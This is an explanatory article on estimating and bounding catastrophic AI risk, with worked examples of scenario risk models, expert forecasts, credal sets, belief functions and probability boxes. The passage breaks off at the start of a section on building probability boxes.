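# Bounding Catastrophic AI Risk Estimates with Minimal Distributional Assumptions

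## How catastrophic AI risk is estimated

A catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that an artificial intelligence system causes harm on a very large scale, or helps someone to cause it. Examples are a pandemic that terrorists start with an AI model's advice, a cyberattack that takes down a power grid, and the loss of human control over AI systems. Governments and AI developers want estimates of these risks to help them decide which systems to release and what precautions to require. They cannot rely on past records, since most of these harms have never happened. Analysts therefore build an estimate from parts, each of which needs a probability distribution. They usually choose the distributions for convenience, because they have no data that would favour one over another. A more modest approach is to bound the risk by finding limits that hold under every distribution consistent with what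 is known.

### Risk models and safety cases

A risk model estimates risk by combining how often attempts or faults occur, how likely they are to succeed and how much harm they do. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, divide the work into scenario building, which traces the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation, which attaches a likelihood and a severity to those steps. They object that developers mostly measure what a model can do and stop there. A high score on a hacking test indicates a hazard, but the damage also depends on who gets hold of the model, whom they attack and how good the defences are, none of which the test measures.

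A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It starts from a top claim, such as that releasing a certain model adds only a tolerable amount of risk from cybercrime, and breaks it into smaller claims until a reviewer can check the basis for each one. Some of these claims involve numbers, and risk models provide evidence for them. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a claim that the developer has identified and estimated all the key hazards, which a set of modelled scenarios and their estimates would support. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes risk models as filling the "evidence layer" of a safety case. A safety case with sound reasoning can still be wrong if these estimates are wrong, so the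 method used to produce them matters.

### Distributions, tails and two kinds of uncertainty

A probability distribution spreads a total probability of 1 over the values an uncertain quantity might take. A quantile is the value that the quantity stays below with a stated probability. For example, the median is the 50th percentile. The exceedance probability is the probability that the quantity is larger than a stated level, so it is 5% at the 95th percentile. The tail is the extreme, improbable part of the distribution, here the part with the greatest harm.

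The mean is the average of all possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and the tail can dominate it. Suppose 99 out of 100 incidents kill ten people and the hundredth kills a million. The median and the 95th percentile are both 10 deaths, but the mean is about 10,010. Someone who knew the median and the 95th percentile exactly still couldn't estimate the mean from them.

A distribution can be wide because the world is random (aleatory uncertainty) or because the analyst is ignorant (epistemic uncertainty). A coin known to be fair has a probability of 1/2 of landing heads because the toss is random, while a coin of unknown bias may deserve the same probability on the first toss because the analyst is ignorant of the bias. The probability of ten heads in a row is 1/1,024 for the fair coin. For the unknown coin it depends on the prior, meaning the probabilities the analyst holds before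 taking a body of evidence into account. (The posterior is the probabilities held afterwards.) If every bias from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the probability of ten heads is 1/11. If the coin is equally likely to have two heads or two tails, it is 1/2. All three coins have a probability of 1/2 of landing heads on the first toss, but their probabilities of ten heads differ by a factor of up to 512.

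AI risk looks much more like the unknown coin. Touzet and colleagues describe the uncertainty about advanced AI as largely epistemic, because historical data are scarce and developers, who train these systems instead of designing them part by part, have no blueprint for predicting how they will behave.

### The scenario method, step by step

After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues reported that there is no consensus yet on how to model AI risk. One of the most detailed proposals is a six-step method from the research organisation SaferAI, set out by Murray and colleagues. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyberattack.

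The first step is to choose scenarios. Murray and colleagues combined types of attacker, target and attack method, which gave 560 combinations, and kept nine, favouring attacks that were common in the past, realistic, and likely to benefit from AI. In one of them, a mid-level criminal group breaks into a small firm through a flaw in a public-facing application and holds its data to ransom. Leaving a scenario out has the same effect on the total as giving it a probability of zero. The team acknowledges that its selection favours familiar kinds of attack and could miss new ones, such as an AI agent attacking autonomous vehicles with an AI worm. They expect new kinds of attack to make up a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months, but base this on judgement rather than measurement.

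Next comes the structure of the calculation. For each scenario,

risk = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success.

The chance of success breaks down further, into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of 14 attacker objectives such as gaining initial access. An attacker who must complete every step succeeds with probability p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ, where each p is the chance of completing a step given success in the earlier ones. Where several independent routes lead to the same goal, the chance that at least one works is 1 minus the product of their chances of failure. Textbook versions of these formulas include a "leak" term for routes that nobody has thought of. Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity, a choice that can only lower the stated chance of success. (Other risk models have a similar shape. GovAI's *Assessing the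 Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* breaks the risk into the attackers' capability, their willingness and the resulting damage.)

The third step, the baseline, has the most data behind it. The team uses incident reports, police and industry statistics, and case studies to estimate every factor for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. A specialist then reviews the estimates. As a test, Murray and colleagues secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one reviewer, and he objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers can catch gross errors in a field with plenty of incidents, but we can infer little from it about fields without them.

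The fourth step is to measure what AI systems can do, so that the analyst can estimate the uplift, which is the effect of AI relative to the baseline. The cyber study used the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Neither covers social engineering (tricking people into giving access), although several scenarios depend on it. The team assumed that skill at the benchmark tasks gives some indication of skill at tasks they don't cover.

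In the fifth step, experts turn benchmark results into factors. The question is roughly, "If a given task is the hardest that an AI model can reliably solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with full access to the model could develop this type of malware?" Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again. Nobody has a record of attacks sorted by the benchmark score of the attacker's AI model, so both the centre and the width of each estimate are judgements.

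Nine cybersecurity experts followed this process for the ransomware scenario. Because one risk model can take up to a month of their part-time work, the team also used language models to simulate experts. The simulated experts gave probabilities close to those of the human experts but predicted much less uplift in quantities such as the number of attackers. In the cyber study, Murray and colleagues call these lower predictions "more conservative", although in safety work a conservative assumption is normally one that does not understate the risk.

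The sixth step turns a few numbers from each expert into a full curve. Murray and colleagues fit a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves confined between 0 and 1, to every probability. For quantities they use a related distribution, the PERT, which has a minimum a, a most likely value m, a maximum b and a mean of (a + 4m + b)/6. A computer adjusts a and b until the curve matches the expert's interval. They say they use one family throughout because it keeps the procedure uniform, can take lopsided shapes and excludes impossible values. None of these reasons is based on observed losses from cybercrime. They name the gamma and log-normal distributions as alternatives for costs.

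This is the clearest case of a distribution chosen without data, and the choice matters most in the tail. An expert who is 90% sure that the damage lies between two limits leaves a 10% chance that it lies outside them but does not say how far outside, so the choice of curve determines that. A PERT curve gives no probability to damage above its maximum, b, whereas a log-normal curve through the same upper limit would have no maximum.

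The analyst then uses these curves to run a Monte Carlo simulation. In each round, the computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's curves, and calculates and stores the resulting risk. After many rounds, the stored results form a distribution that supports statements such as "there is an X% probability of more than $Y in annual damage". This method gives all experts equal weight, whatever their skill, because each is equally likely to be picked. It also assumes that the number of attackers does not rise with the chance of success, although Murray and colleagues note that one could expect it to.

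The simulation also covers only one of the two kinds of uncertainty. All its random draws represent ignorance about the factors, and it averages out random variation between years. It therefore produces a distribution for the expected damage per year, which does not show how the damage is spread over time. An average of one death a year could mean either one death every year or a yearly chance of one in a million that a million people die. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably underestimates the total risk where the tail is fat, that is, where probabilities fall off slowly as the harm grows. They recommend modelling tail risks separately.

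Seven of the nine cyber scenarios showed more risk with the AI systems of 2025 than without AI, and the estimates rose again for a hypothetical system able to solve every task in both benchmarks. The human experts disagreed far more about quantities than about probabilities, which must fall between 0 and 1, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. This is a problem for estimating catastrophic risk, because the estimates are least precise for the largest harms and the most capable systems. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet, but publish them so that experts can see where they disagree.

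### How far expert estimates spread

For the largest harms, forecasters often estimate the final probability directly, without decomposing it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey from May and June 2026 about a catastrophe, directly caused by AI, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. The median expert put the probability of such an event by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly and 10% if it progresses rapidly. For a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, the median expert's estimate was 62%.

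Medians hide most of the disagreement. In the spring of 2023 the same institute brought together eleven people who were sceptical about AI risk, most of them "superforecasters" with an outstanding record of predicting world events, and eleven who were concerned about it. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation by 2100. The median was initially 0.001 among the sceptics and 0.25 among the concerned participants, 250 times as high. After eight weeks of reading and argument, the medians were 0.0012 and 0.20. The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and might reduce their disagreement. Learning the answer to one of the best they found would, in expectation, close about a twentieth of the gap.

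Other estimates fall in between. According to *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), users of the prediction platform Metaculus gave a mean probability of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 as of March 2026, with AI accounting for about 3 percentage points. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord put the total at one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI. Some of the spread comes from differing definitions, since a collapse, a death toll of 10% and extinction are different events, but the 2023 gap was between estimates that used the same definition.

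### The objection that such numbers cannot guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, conclude that governments should not rely on these forecasts at all. They argue that a state owes people a justification when it restricts what they may do, and that a probability has no authority by itself. They know of only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic.

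A forecaster can estimate a risk from past cases, from theory or by subjective judgement. Car insurers use past cases, but extinction through AI has no reference class, meaning no set of similar past events to count. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species are not evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Theory works for asteroids, because physics and thousands of small impacts allow an extrapolation to large ones, but no comparable theory exists for technological progress and its governance. That leaves subjective judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor point to a large forecasting tournament in 2022, in which the middle half of the AI experts put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. They found that the written rationales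 contained mostly the same speculation that lay people engage in.

The essay argues that a forecaster's record, a common reason to trust a subjective forecast, is weak evidence of accuracy on very small probabilities. In its example, one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below a floor ε of 1%. Their forecasts differ only slightly, and only for the fraction ε of events whose probability is below the floor. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, the average difference in score is on the order of ε². Chance variation in the average score over n forecasts is about √(0.1/n), so n must be on the order of 1/ε⁴, or a hundred million, before the better forecaster reliably scores higher. With the Brier score, which uses squared errors, the number is on the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

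These totals assume that the two people forecast different events. If both answer the same questions, most of the noise cancels, and about a hundred thousand questions would be enough under either rule. No forecaster answers nearly that many, so a habit of overstating tail risks would still hardly show in anyone's record.

Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that forecasters tend to overestimate the risk. People who find AI frightening are more likely to study its risks, and the logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecast of zero if the event then happens. *The Economics of p(doom)* notes an incentive in the opposite direction. Forecasters on Metaculus can safely bet on survival, because their points won't matter if everyone is dead. Estimates may therefore be biased either way. If they are as uninformative as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, they cannot be used to show that the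 risk is small either. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI development, which is a claim about political legitimacy more than about probability.

Part of the objection doesn't apply to a bound, because a bound is a weaker claim. An analyst who puts a risk at 3% has to defend that figure against both 1% and 10%, but one who says "at most 10%" only has to show that the risk isn't higher, and is still right if the real figure is 3% or zero. Similarly, if a limit on expected deaths holds for every distribution that fits an expert's stated quantiles, the analyst doesn't have to defend the choice of a Beta distribution. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves want policies that are compatible with a range of possible estimates, which requires someone to specify the range.

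This reply has limits. The interval from 0.001 to 0.25 records opinions, and the true value may lie outside it. A bound computed from expert quantiles is only as good as those quantiles, so the objection still applies fully to a 95th percentile that no evidence supports. A bound that assumes very little can also be vacuous, meaning so wide that it excludes nothing of interest. Bounding avoids an unsupported choice of probability distribution, but it doesn't improve the underlying evidence. It is therefore probably more useful for a specific kind of attack with some historical precedent than for extinction.

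### An invented example

The following numbers are invented. Suppose a developer plans to release an AI model that might help people attempt attacks with many victims, and the assessors can agree on two quantiles for each of three inputs.

| Input | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| N, attempts per year | 1 | 10 |
| S, chance of success per attempt | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| H, deaths per success | 100 | 10,000 |

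N is a yearly rate, S is a probability and H is an average. The gap between the two columns reflects the assessors' uncertainty about the true values. The expected number of deaths a year is L = N × S × H.

The assessors have not specified the shapes of the three distributions between or beyond these points, or whether high values of one input tend to go with high values of another. They want to know how large the mean of L could be and how likely L is to exceed any given level.

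## Imprecise probability: a set of probabilities instead of one

The assessors in the invented example agreed on two quantiles for each input, but infinitely many distributions have those quantiles. An analyst who wants a single answer has to pick one distribution for each input. Imprecise probability is a family of methods for keeping all the distributions and calculating the resulting range of answers.

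### Credal sets

A credal set is the set of all probability distributions that fit what an analyst knows. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any member of the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, lists several situations that lead to such a set, including known limits on a quantity, poorly understood dependence, and a choice between models that all look acceptable. (A probability box, which confines a distribution between two curves, is one way to write down a credal set.)

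The economist Daniel Ellsberg devised the standard example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) retells. An urn holds 90 marbles, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The probability of drawing red is exactly 1/3. For blue, the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is 2/3. The upper probability of an event equals 1 minus the lower probability that it doesn't happen, so "not blue" has a lower probability of 1/3. The set also contains information that the intervals leave out. The probabilities of blue and yellow each range from 0 to 2/3, but they add up to 2/3 in every member of the set, so they can't both be 2/3.

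Many people prefer betting on red to betting on blue, but also prefer betting on "blue or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". No single distribution can justify both choices, since the first requires red to be more likely than blue and the second requires the opposite. Both make sense for someone who compares lower probabilities, because red has a lower probability of 1/3 and blue has 0, while "blue or yellow" has 2/3 and "red or yellow" has 1/3.

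A credal set can also represent the separate opinions of people who disagree. In the 2023 forecasting exercise, the initial medians of the sceptics and the concerned group average about 0.13, a figure that neither group believed. Averaging can also lose something that people agree on. Suppose two experts both consider events X and Y independent, but one gives each event a probability of 1/3 and the other gives each 2/3. The averaged probability of each event is 1/2, so if the events were independent, the probability of both would be 1/4. The experts' average probability of both is instead 5/18, which makes X and Y dependent.

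### Walley's reading: buying and selling prices

In *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems* (1996), Peter Walley interprets lower and upper probabilities as betting prices. A person's lower probability for an event is the highest price at which they would buy a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and their upper probability is the lowest price at which they would sell it. *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (2018) gives the example of a coin with a lower probability of heads of 0.28 and an upper probability of 0.7. Someone with these probabilities would buy the ticket for less than 28 cents and sell it for more than 70 cents, but needn't do either at prices in between.

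An older theory, by the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, does not allow this gap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal appendix*, de Finetti assumed that anyone who won't buy a bet at some price must be happy to sell it at that price, which leaves one fair price and therefore one probability. Walley calls this assumption the "dogma of precision" and objects that a person who knows very little about an event may have no good reason to take either side of the bet.

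The same idea works for payoffs other than $1, and the prices are then lower and upper expectations. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* describes a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn and wins 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. If he knows only that the urn contains no black balls, he should pay up to 5,000 euros to play, because he can't lose money. Once he has drawn a ball, but before he sees its colour, he should sell the prize for anything above 10,000.

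Prices have to be consistent with one another. Suppose the host offers a second prize on the same draw, worth 9,000 euros for black, 5,000 for red and nothing for green. A contestant who pays 5,000 for the first prize and 5,500 for the second spends 10,500 on two prizes that together never pay more than 10,000. Walley's theory rules out prices that guarantee a loss like this. It also requires coherence, meaning that people must accept what their own prices imply. If the contestant would pay 5,000 for the first prize, he should also be willing to sell the second for 5,000 rather than hold out for 6,000, because selling it leaves him at least as well off as buying the first, whichever ball he draws.

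By a theorem, buying prices are coherent exactly when they are the lowest expectations over some credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. An analyst can therefore work with either prices or credal sets and get the same numbers. Credal sets are easier to work with for human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

### Natural extension: what a few judgements imply

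Natural extension is the procedure for finding the tightest bounds that follow from a list of judgements. Suppose some assessors sort the coming year into three outcomes: no successful attack, a small attack that kills 10 people, and a large one that kills 1,000. They are willing to defend only two statements. The probability of a successful attack is between 2% and 10%, and a large attack is at most half as likely as a small one. If s and l are the probabilities of a small and a large attack, then

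0.02 ≤ s + l ≤ 0.10 and 0 ≤ l ≤ s/2.

The second statement means that l is at most a third of s + l. The upper probability of a large attack is therefore a third of 10%, or 3.33%, and its lower probability is 0.

The expected number of deaths is 10s + 1,000l. The constraints and this formula are linear, so the formula's smallest and largest values occur at corners of the permitted region, which has four.

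| Small attack, s | Large attack, l | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0% | 0.2 |
| 10% | 0% | 1 |
| 1.33% | 0.67% | 6.8 |
| 6.67% | 3.33% | 34 |

The expected number of deaths is between 0.2 and 34. Each end belongs to a distribution that satisfies every constraint, so narrowing the range requires another judgement. Of the judgements in the table, a limit of 1% on the probability of a large attack would narrow it most. If the assessors could defend that limit, the upper expectation would fall from 34 to 10.9.

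*Probability boxes on totally preordered spaces for multivariate modelling* (2011) describes natural extension as the most conservative, or "least-committal", way to extend a set of judgements. It is conservative in that it adds nothing to the judgements at either end of the range. The procedure also exposes contradictions. If the assessors added that a large attack has a probability of at least 5%, no distribution would satisfy all their statements, so the credal set would be empty and there would be no bounds to report.

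Natural extension also works when an analyst knows the probabilities of two events but not how they are related. If the events have probabilities p and q, then

max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ probability of both ≤ min(p, q).

In the example from the first section, the number of attempts N and the chance of success S each have a 5% probability of exceeding their 95th percentile. The probability that both exceed their 95th percentiles is between 0 and 5%. An analyst who assumed independence would calculate 0.25%, a twentieth of the upper bound.

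### Confidence intervals and distributions over probabilities

An interval between a lower and an upper probability differs from a confidence interval, which requires data and a model of how the data arose. Suppose an attack fails in all of 100 independent trials. The 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate is about 3%, because a true rate of 3% would produce 100 failures only about 5% of the time. The 95% means that, over many repetitions, limits calculated this way lie above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The range of 0 to 3.33% for a large attack has no such percentage. It follows with certainty from the assessors' two statements, and it may be wrong if either statement is wrong.

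The interval also doesn't mean that every value inside it is equally likely. That would be a distribution over probabilities, and its average would commit the analyst to a single probability again, which the analyst wanted to avoid. If someone considers every possible proportion of blue marbles in Ellsberg's urn equally likely, their average probability of blue is 1/3, the same as for red. Not knowing the proportion then doesn't affect the probability for a single draw, just as not knowing the coin's bias doesn't affect the probability for its first toss.

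Someone also has to choose that distribution, and treating all values as equally likely gives different results depending on how they describe the quantity. Suppose attacks occur at an unknown rate of 1 to 10 a year, so the average gap between them is a tenth of a year to a whole year. If all rates are equally likely, the probability of more than five attacks a year is 5/9, or 56%. If all gaps are equally likely, it is 1/9, or 11%. The rate and the gap describe the same thing, and the analyst has no reason to prefer either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that climate modellers face this problem with ice in clouds, because they can describe the same process by how fast the ice falls or by how long it stays up. Using the set of all distributions between the two limits avoids the problem, since the set is the same under either description. However, it gives only a vacuous answer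 to the question about five attacks, since the probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

Researchers also disagree about whether one member of the credal set is the correct one. On the "sensitivity analysis" reading, which *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations* describes, an ideal distribution exists but the analyst doesn't know which it is. Walley's reading does not require such a distribution. Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, compare Walley's reading to a poll in which some voters are undecided. The lower figure for a candidate is the share of voters who have pledged their vote to that candidate, and the upper figure is the share who haven't pledged it to the opponent. The pollster could not close the gap by learning what the undecided voters really prefer, because they haven't made up their minds. Both readings give the same bounds on a risk.

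### Belief functions and the CSET brief

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a related theory for weighing evidence, which lets analysts assign part of the weight to "don't know". *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, recommends this theory for AI risk. Like Touzet and colleagues, Lohn considers the uncertainty mostly epistemic, and he argues that a probability distribution imposes a structure that analysts can rarely justify.

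His main example is a six-sided die. The observer has seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank. Belief is the strength of the evidence for an outcome. One side certainly has a star, so the belief in a star is 1/6. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence against the outcome. Two sides certainly have no star, so the plausibility of a star is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might assume that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones and say 1/3.

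Lohn writes such a state of knowledge as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is the certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is the certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. Belief is C and plausibility is C + I. For the die, where rolling a star stands in for a catastrophe, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. To turn a triplet into a single probability, Lohn leaves out I and calculates C/(C + N), which gives 1/3 for the die.

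Very different triplets can produce the same probability. Both [0.25, 0.75, 0] and [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] give 0.25, but the plausibility of a catastrophe is 0.25 in the first and 0.997 in the second. Lohn points out that the sceptical and concerned forecasters could have had the same belief in a catastrophe. If the sceptics' triplet were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's were [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], they would disagree only about the evidence against a catastrophe and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, so we don't know whether they did have the same belief.

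The theory also has rules for combining sources. Lohn imagines two independent experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Suppose neither admits any ignorance, so that their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.20, 0.80, 0]. The first step is to multiply their weights:

- Both point to a catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03.
- Both point to no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68.
- They contradict each other: 0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.29.

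Dempster's rule discards the 0.29 and divides the rest by 0.71 so that it adds up to 1 again. Belief and plausibility are then both 0.03/0.71, or 0.042. Yager's rule counts the 0.29 as ignorance, so the belief stays at 0.03 and the plausibility is 0.03 + 0.29 = 0.32. Dempster's rule is suitable if both experts are reliable, because a contradiction then can't be right and its weight belongs to the outcomes on which they agree. Yager's rule is more suitable if the experts contradict each other because each has only part of the relevant information.

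With no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem, starting from even odds and treating each expert as a separate piece of evidence. Estimates of 15% and 20% are both below 50%, so each counts as evidence against a catastrophe, and together they give 4.2%. If the experts have read the same articles, this counts the same evidence twice. Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling for that case, a kind of averaging that would give about 17% here. An assessor who wrongly treated the experts as independent would understate the combined estimate by a factor of four.

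The results also depend on what the experts mean by the other 85% and 80%. Lohn considers two more possibilities. In one, the remainder is all ignorance. In the other, the experts admit no ignorance, but the analyst considers them only 30% reliable, multiplies their certainties by 0.3, and assigns the rest to ignorance.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
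| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Dempster | 0.078 | 0.58 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, experts 30% reliable | Yager | 0.076 | 0.59 |

Belief and plausibility can be read as lower and upper probabilities when they come from a single body of evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix*, every belief function gives the lower probabilities of some credal set, and for the die that set runs from 1/6 to 4/6. This reading can fail when evidence is combined, as the row for ignorance shows. One expert's evidence supports a probability of at least 15% and the other's supports at least 20%. A probability of 25% is compatible with both, yet it is below the combined belief of 0.32. The combined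 figure is higher because the rule adds up support from sources that it assumes are independent, whereas a credal set would keep every probability that fits both experts' evidence. Lohn also warns against reading the figures this way and concedes that the rules can lead to strange results. An analyst therefore can't rely on 0.32 as a lower bound or 0.042 as an upper bound.

Even so, the triplet is useful for questioning an expert because it separates evidence of safety from a lack of evidence of danger, though it doesn't make the expert's answers more accurate. Lohn describes belief and plausibility as attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and advises policymakers to be as sceptical of them as of expert probabilities.

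### Inertia: a set that cannot learn

Some objections to credal sets, such as the philosopher Adam Elga's argument that probabilities should be sharp, concern decisions. Two others concern learning. The usual way to update a credal set is to apply Bayes' theorem to each member separately, and this can go wrong if the set is too wide.

Suppose a test result is 99 times as likely if an AI model is dangerous as if it is harmless. Bayes' theorem then multiplies the odds of danger by 99. A prior probability of 50% becomes 99%, but a prior of one in a million becomes only about one in 10,000. An assessor who claims to know nothing has a credal set containing every prior from 0 to 1. However strong the evidence, some of these priors are so close to 0 that they stay near 0 after updating, while others end up near 1. The interval therefore stays at 0 to 1, which philosophers call belief inertia.

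According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Walley accepts the result but regards the vacuous set as a trivial model of a trivial state of mind. He replies that evidence can still update sets that are close to vacuous. For example, if the prior probability of danger is between 1% and 99%, one such test result moves the interval to between 50% and 99.99%. A second, independent result raises the lower end to 99%.

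The 1% is hard to justify. Many people who favour credal sets do so because they think beliefs should reflect only the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* describes their dilemma. If they keep every prior, they seem unable to learn from evidence, but if they drop some without evidence, they break their own principle. Vallinder, in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, argues that the problem extends beyond a few special cases. The philosopher Susanna Rinard answers that complete ignorance is never a legitimate state of belief. Another proposal is to change the updating rule so that the analyst drops extreme priors that made the observed evidence very improbable.

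For risk assessment, the objection is a good reason to avoid claiming total ignorance, because no test could ever change that position. A limit such as 1% is an assumption the assessor has to defend, but it assumes much less than a complete prior distribution does, and a reviewer can easily see what happens if the limit is 0.1% instead.

### Dilation: evidence that widens the interval

The second objection, called dilation, is that new evidence can widen an interval whatever the evidence turns out to be. Pedersen and Wheeler work through an example from Walley. Someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in some unknown way. Each toss lands heads with a probability of exactly 1/2. By the formula for two events, the probability that both tosses land heads is known only to lie between 0 and 1/2.

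Now an observer learns that the second toss landed heads. The probability that the first did too is

P(first heads, given second heads) = P(both heads) / P(second heads) = P(both heads) / (1/2).

This is twice a number between 0 and 1/2, so it can be anything from 0 to 1. The same happens if the second toss lands tails. The observer started with a probability of exactly 1/2 for the first toss, and either result of the second toss widens this to the vacuous interval from 0 to 1.

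This happens because the second toss may be very informative, but the observer doesn't know how to read it. Heads on the second toss means heads on the first if the tosses always match, and tails if they always differ. The credal set contains both possibilities and everything in between.

The philosopher Roger White considers this kind of result absurd. In his example, someone writes a claim the observer knows nothing about on one side of a fair coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. The person paints over the coin so that nobody can see which side is heads, then tosses it, and it lands with the claim facing up. The coin has then landed heads exactly if the claim is true, so the observer's probability of heads widens from 1/2 to the whole range from 0 to 1. White objects that an observer who knows before the toss that their probability will widen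 to this range whichever side lands up should already give heads that range.

One reply is that a group of people with different opinions about the claim would reasonably do the same thing. They would all start at 1/2 for heads and then disagree, because each would now consider heads exactly as likely as the claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the two results lead to different credal sets, even though the interval for heads is the same. In the two-toss example, a member of the set that expects matching tosses moves to 1 after heads and to 0 after tails, and a member that expects opposite tosses does the reverse. For each member, the average of the two probabilities is still 1/2.

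Pedersen and Wheeler stress that dilation can happen only if the credal set allows dependence. If the observer knows that the tosses are independent and builds the set accordingly, the probability stays at 1/2. They argue that some of the most striking examples come from models that leave out something the analyst knows about how the events are related. Eva and Stern show in *Comparative Opinion Loss* that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so abandoning credal sets would not necessarily prevent them.

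Dilation is still a problem for decisions. With a single probability distribution, free information never makes a decision worse on average, as the statistician I. J. Good showed in 1967, but this guarantee partly fails with a credal set. A risk assessor could face this problem if they had a well-supported base rate for a hazard and then saw the result of a test whose relation to the hazard nobody understood. Even partial knowledge of that relation limits the dilation. If the observer of the two tosses knew that the probability of two heads was between 0.2 and 0.3, learning that the second toss landed heads would widen the interval for heads on the first only to between 0.4 and 0.6.

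## Probability boxes: bounding a distribution without choosing its shape

The credal sets so far described events with a few possible outcomes, such as no attack, a small one or a large one. Most inputs of a risk model can take any value in a range, and nobody can list all the distributions over a range. A probability box, or p-box, instead defines a set of distributions with two curves, and contains every distribution whose cumulative curve runs between them. Williamson and Downs introduced bounds of this kind in 1990, and *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) brought together the main ways of building them.

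### Two curves and two ways to read them

The cumulative distribution F(x) of a quantity X is the probability that X is at most x. It never falls as x increases, and it ends at 1. The exceedance probability, 1 − F(x), is the probability that X is greater than x. A probability box, or p-box, consists of a lower and an upper curve that bound the unknown F at every x. If X is a harm, the upper curve is the optimistic one because it gives a higher probability that the harm is at most x.

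In the invented example, the two percentiles given for the chance of success S already define a p-box. The median is 1 in 100,000 and the 95th percentile is 1 in 1,000, so F is 0.5 at the first value and 0.95 at the second. Because F never decreases, it must lie from 0.5 to 0.95 between those two values. For the same reason, it must lie from 0 to 0.5 below the median and from 0.95 to 1 above the 95th percentile.

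| Value of S | Cumulative probability | Exceedance probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 in 100,000 | 0 to 0.5 | 50% to 100% |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.5 to 0.95 | 5% to 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 0% to 5% |

On a graph with S along the bottom and F up the side, this box looks like three rectangles that climb to the right and touch at their corners. Every rising curve that stays inside the rectangles is a permitted distribution. With a linear S axis, the last rectangle is very flat and takes up 99.9% of the width.

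Reading the graph upwards from a value of S gives a range of probabilities. For example, the probability that S exceeds 1 in 10,000 is between 5% and 50%. Reading across from a probability gives a range of values. The 90th percentile of S is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, and the 99th is between 1 in 1,000 and 1. A log-normal curve through the same two quantiles would give single answers, such as a 21% probability of exceeding 1 in 10,000 and a 99th percentile of about 1 in 150. Both answers lie inside the box, but nothing the assessors agreed on favours them over other values in the box.

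Ferson and colleagues note that the bounds can also be useful when no single distribution exists, for instance because the process changes over time. The chance that an attack succeeds may well change as AI models and defences improve.

### From sparse knowledge to a box

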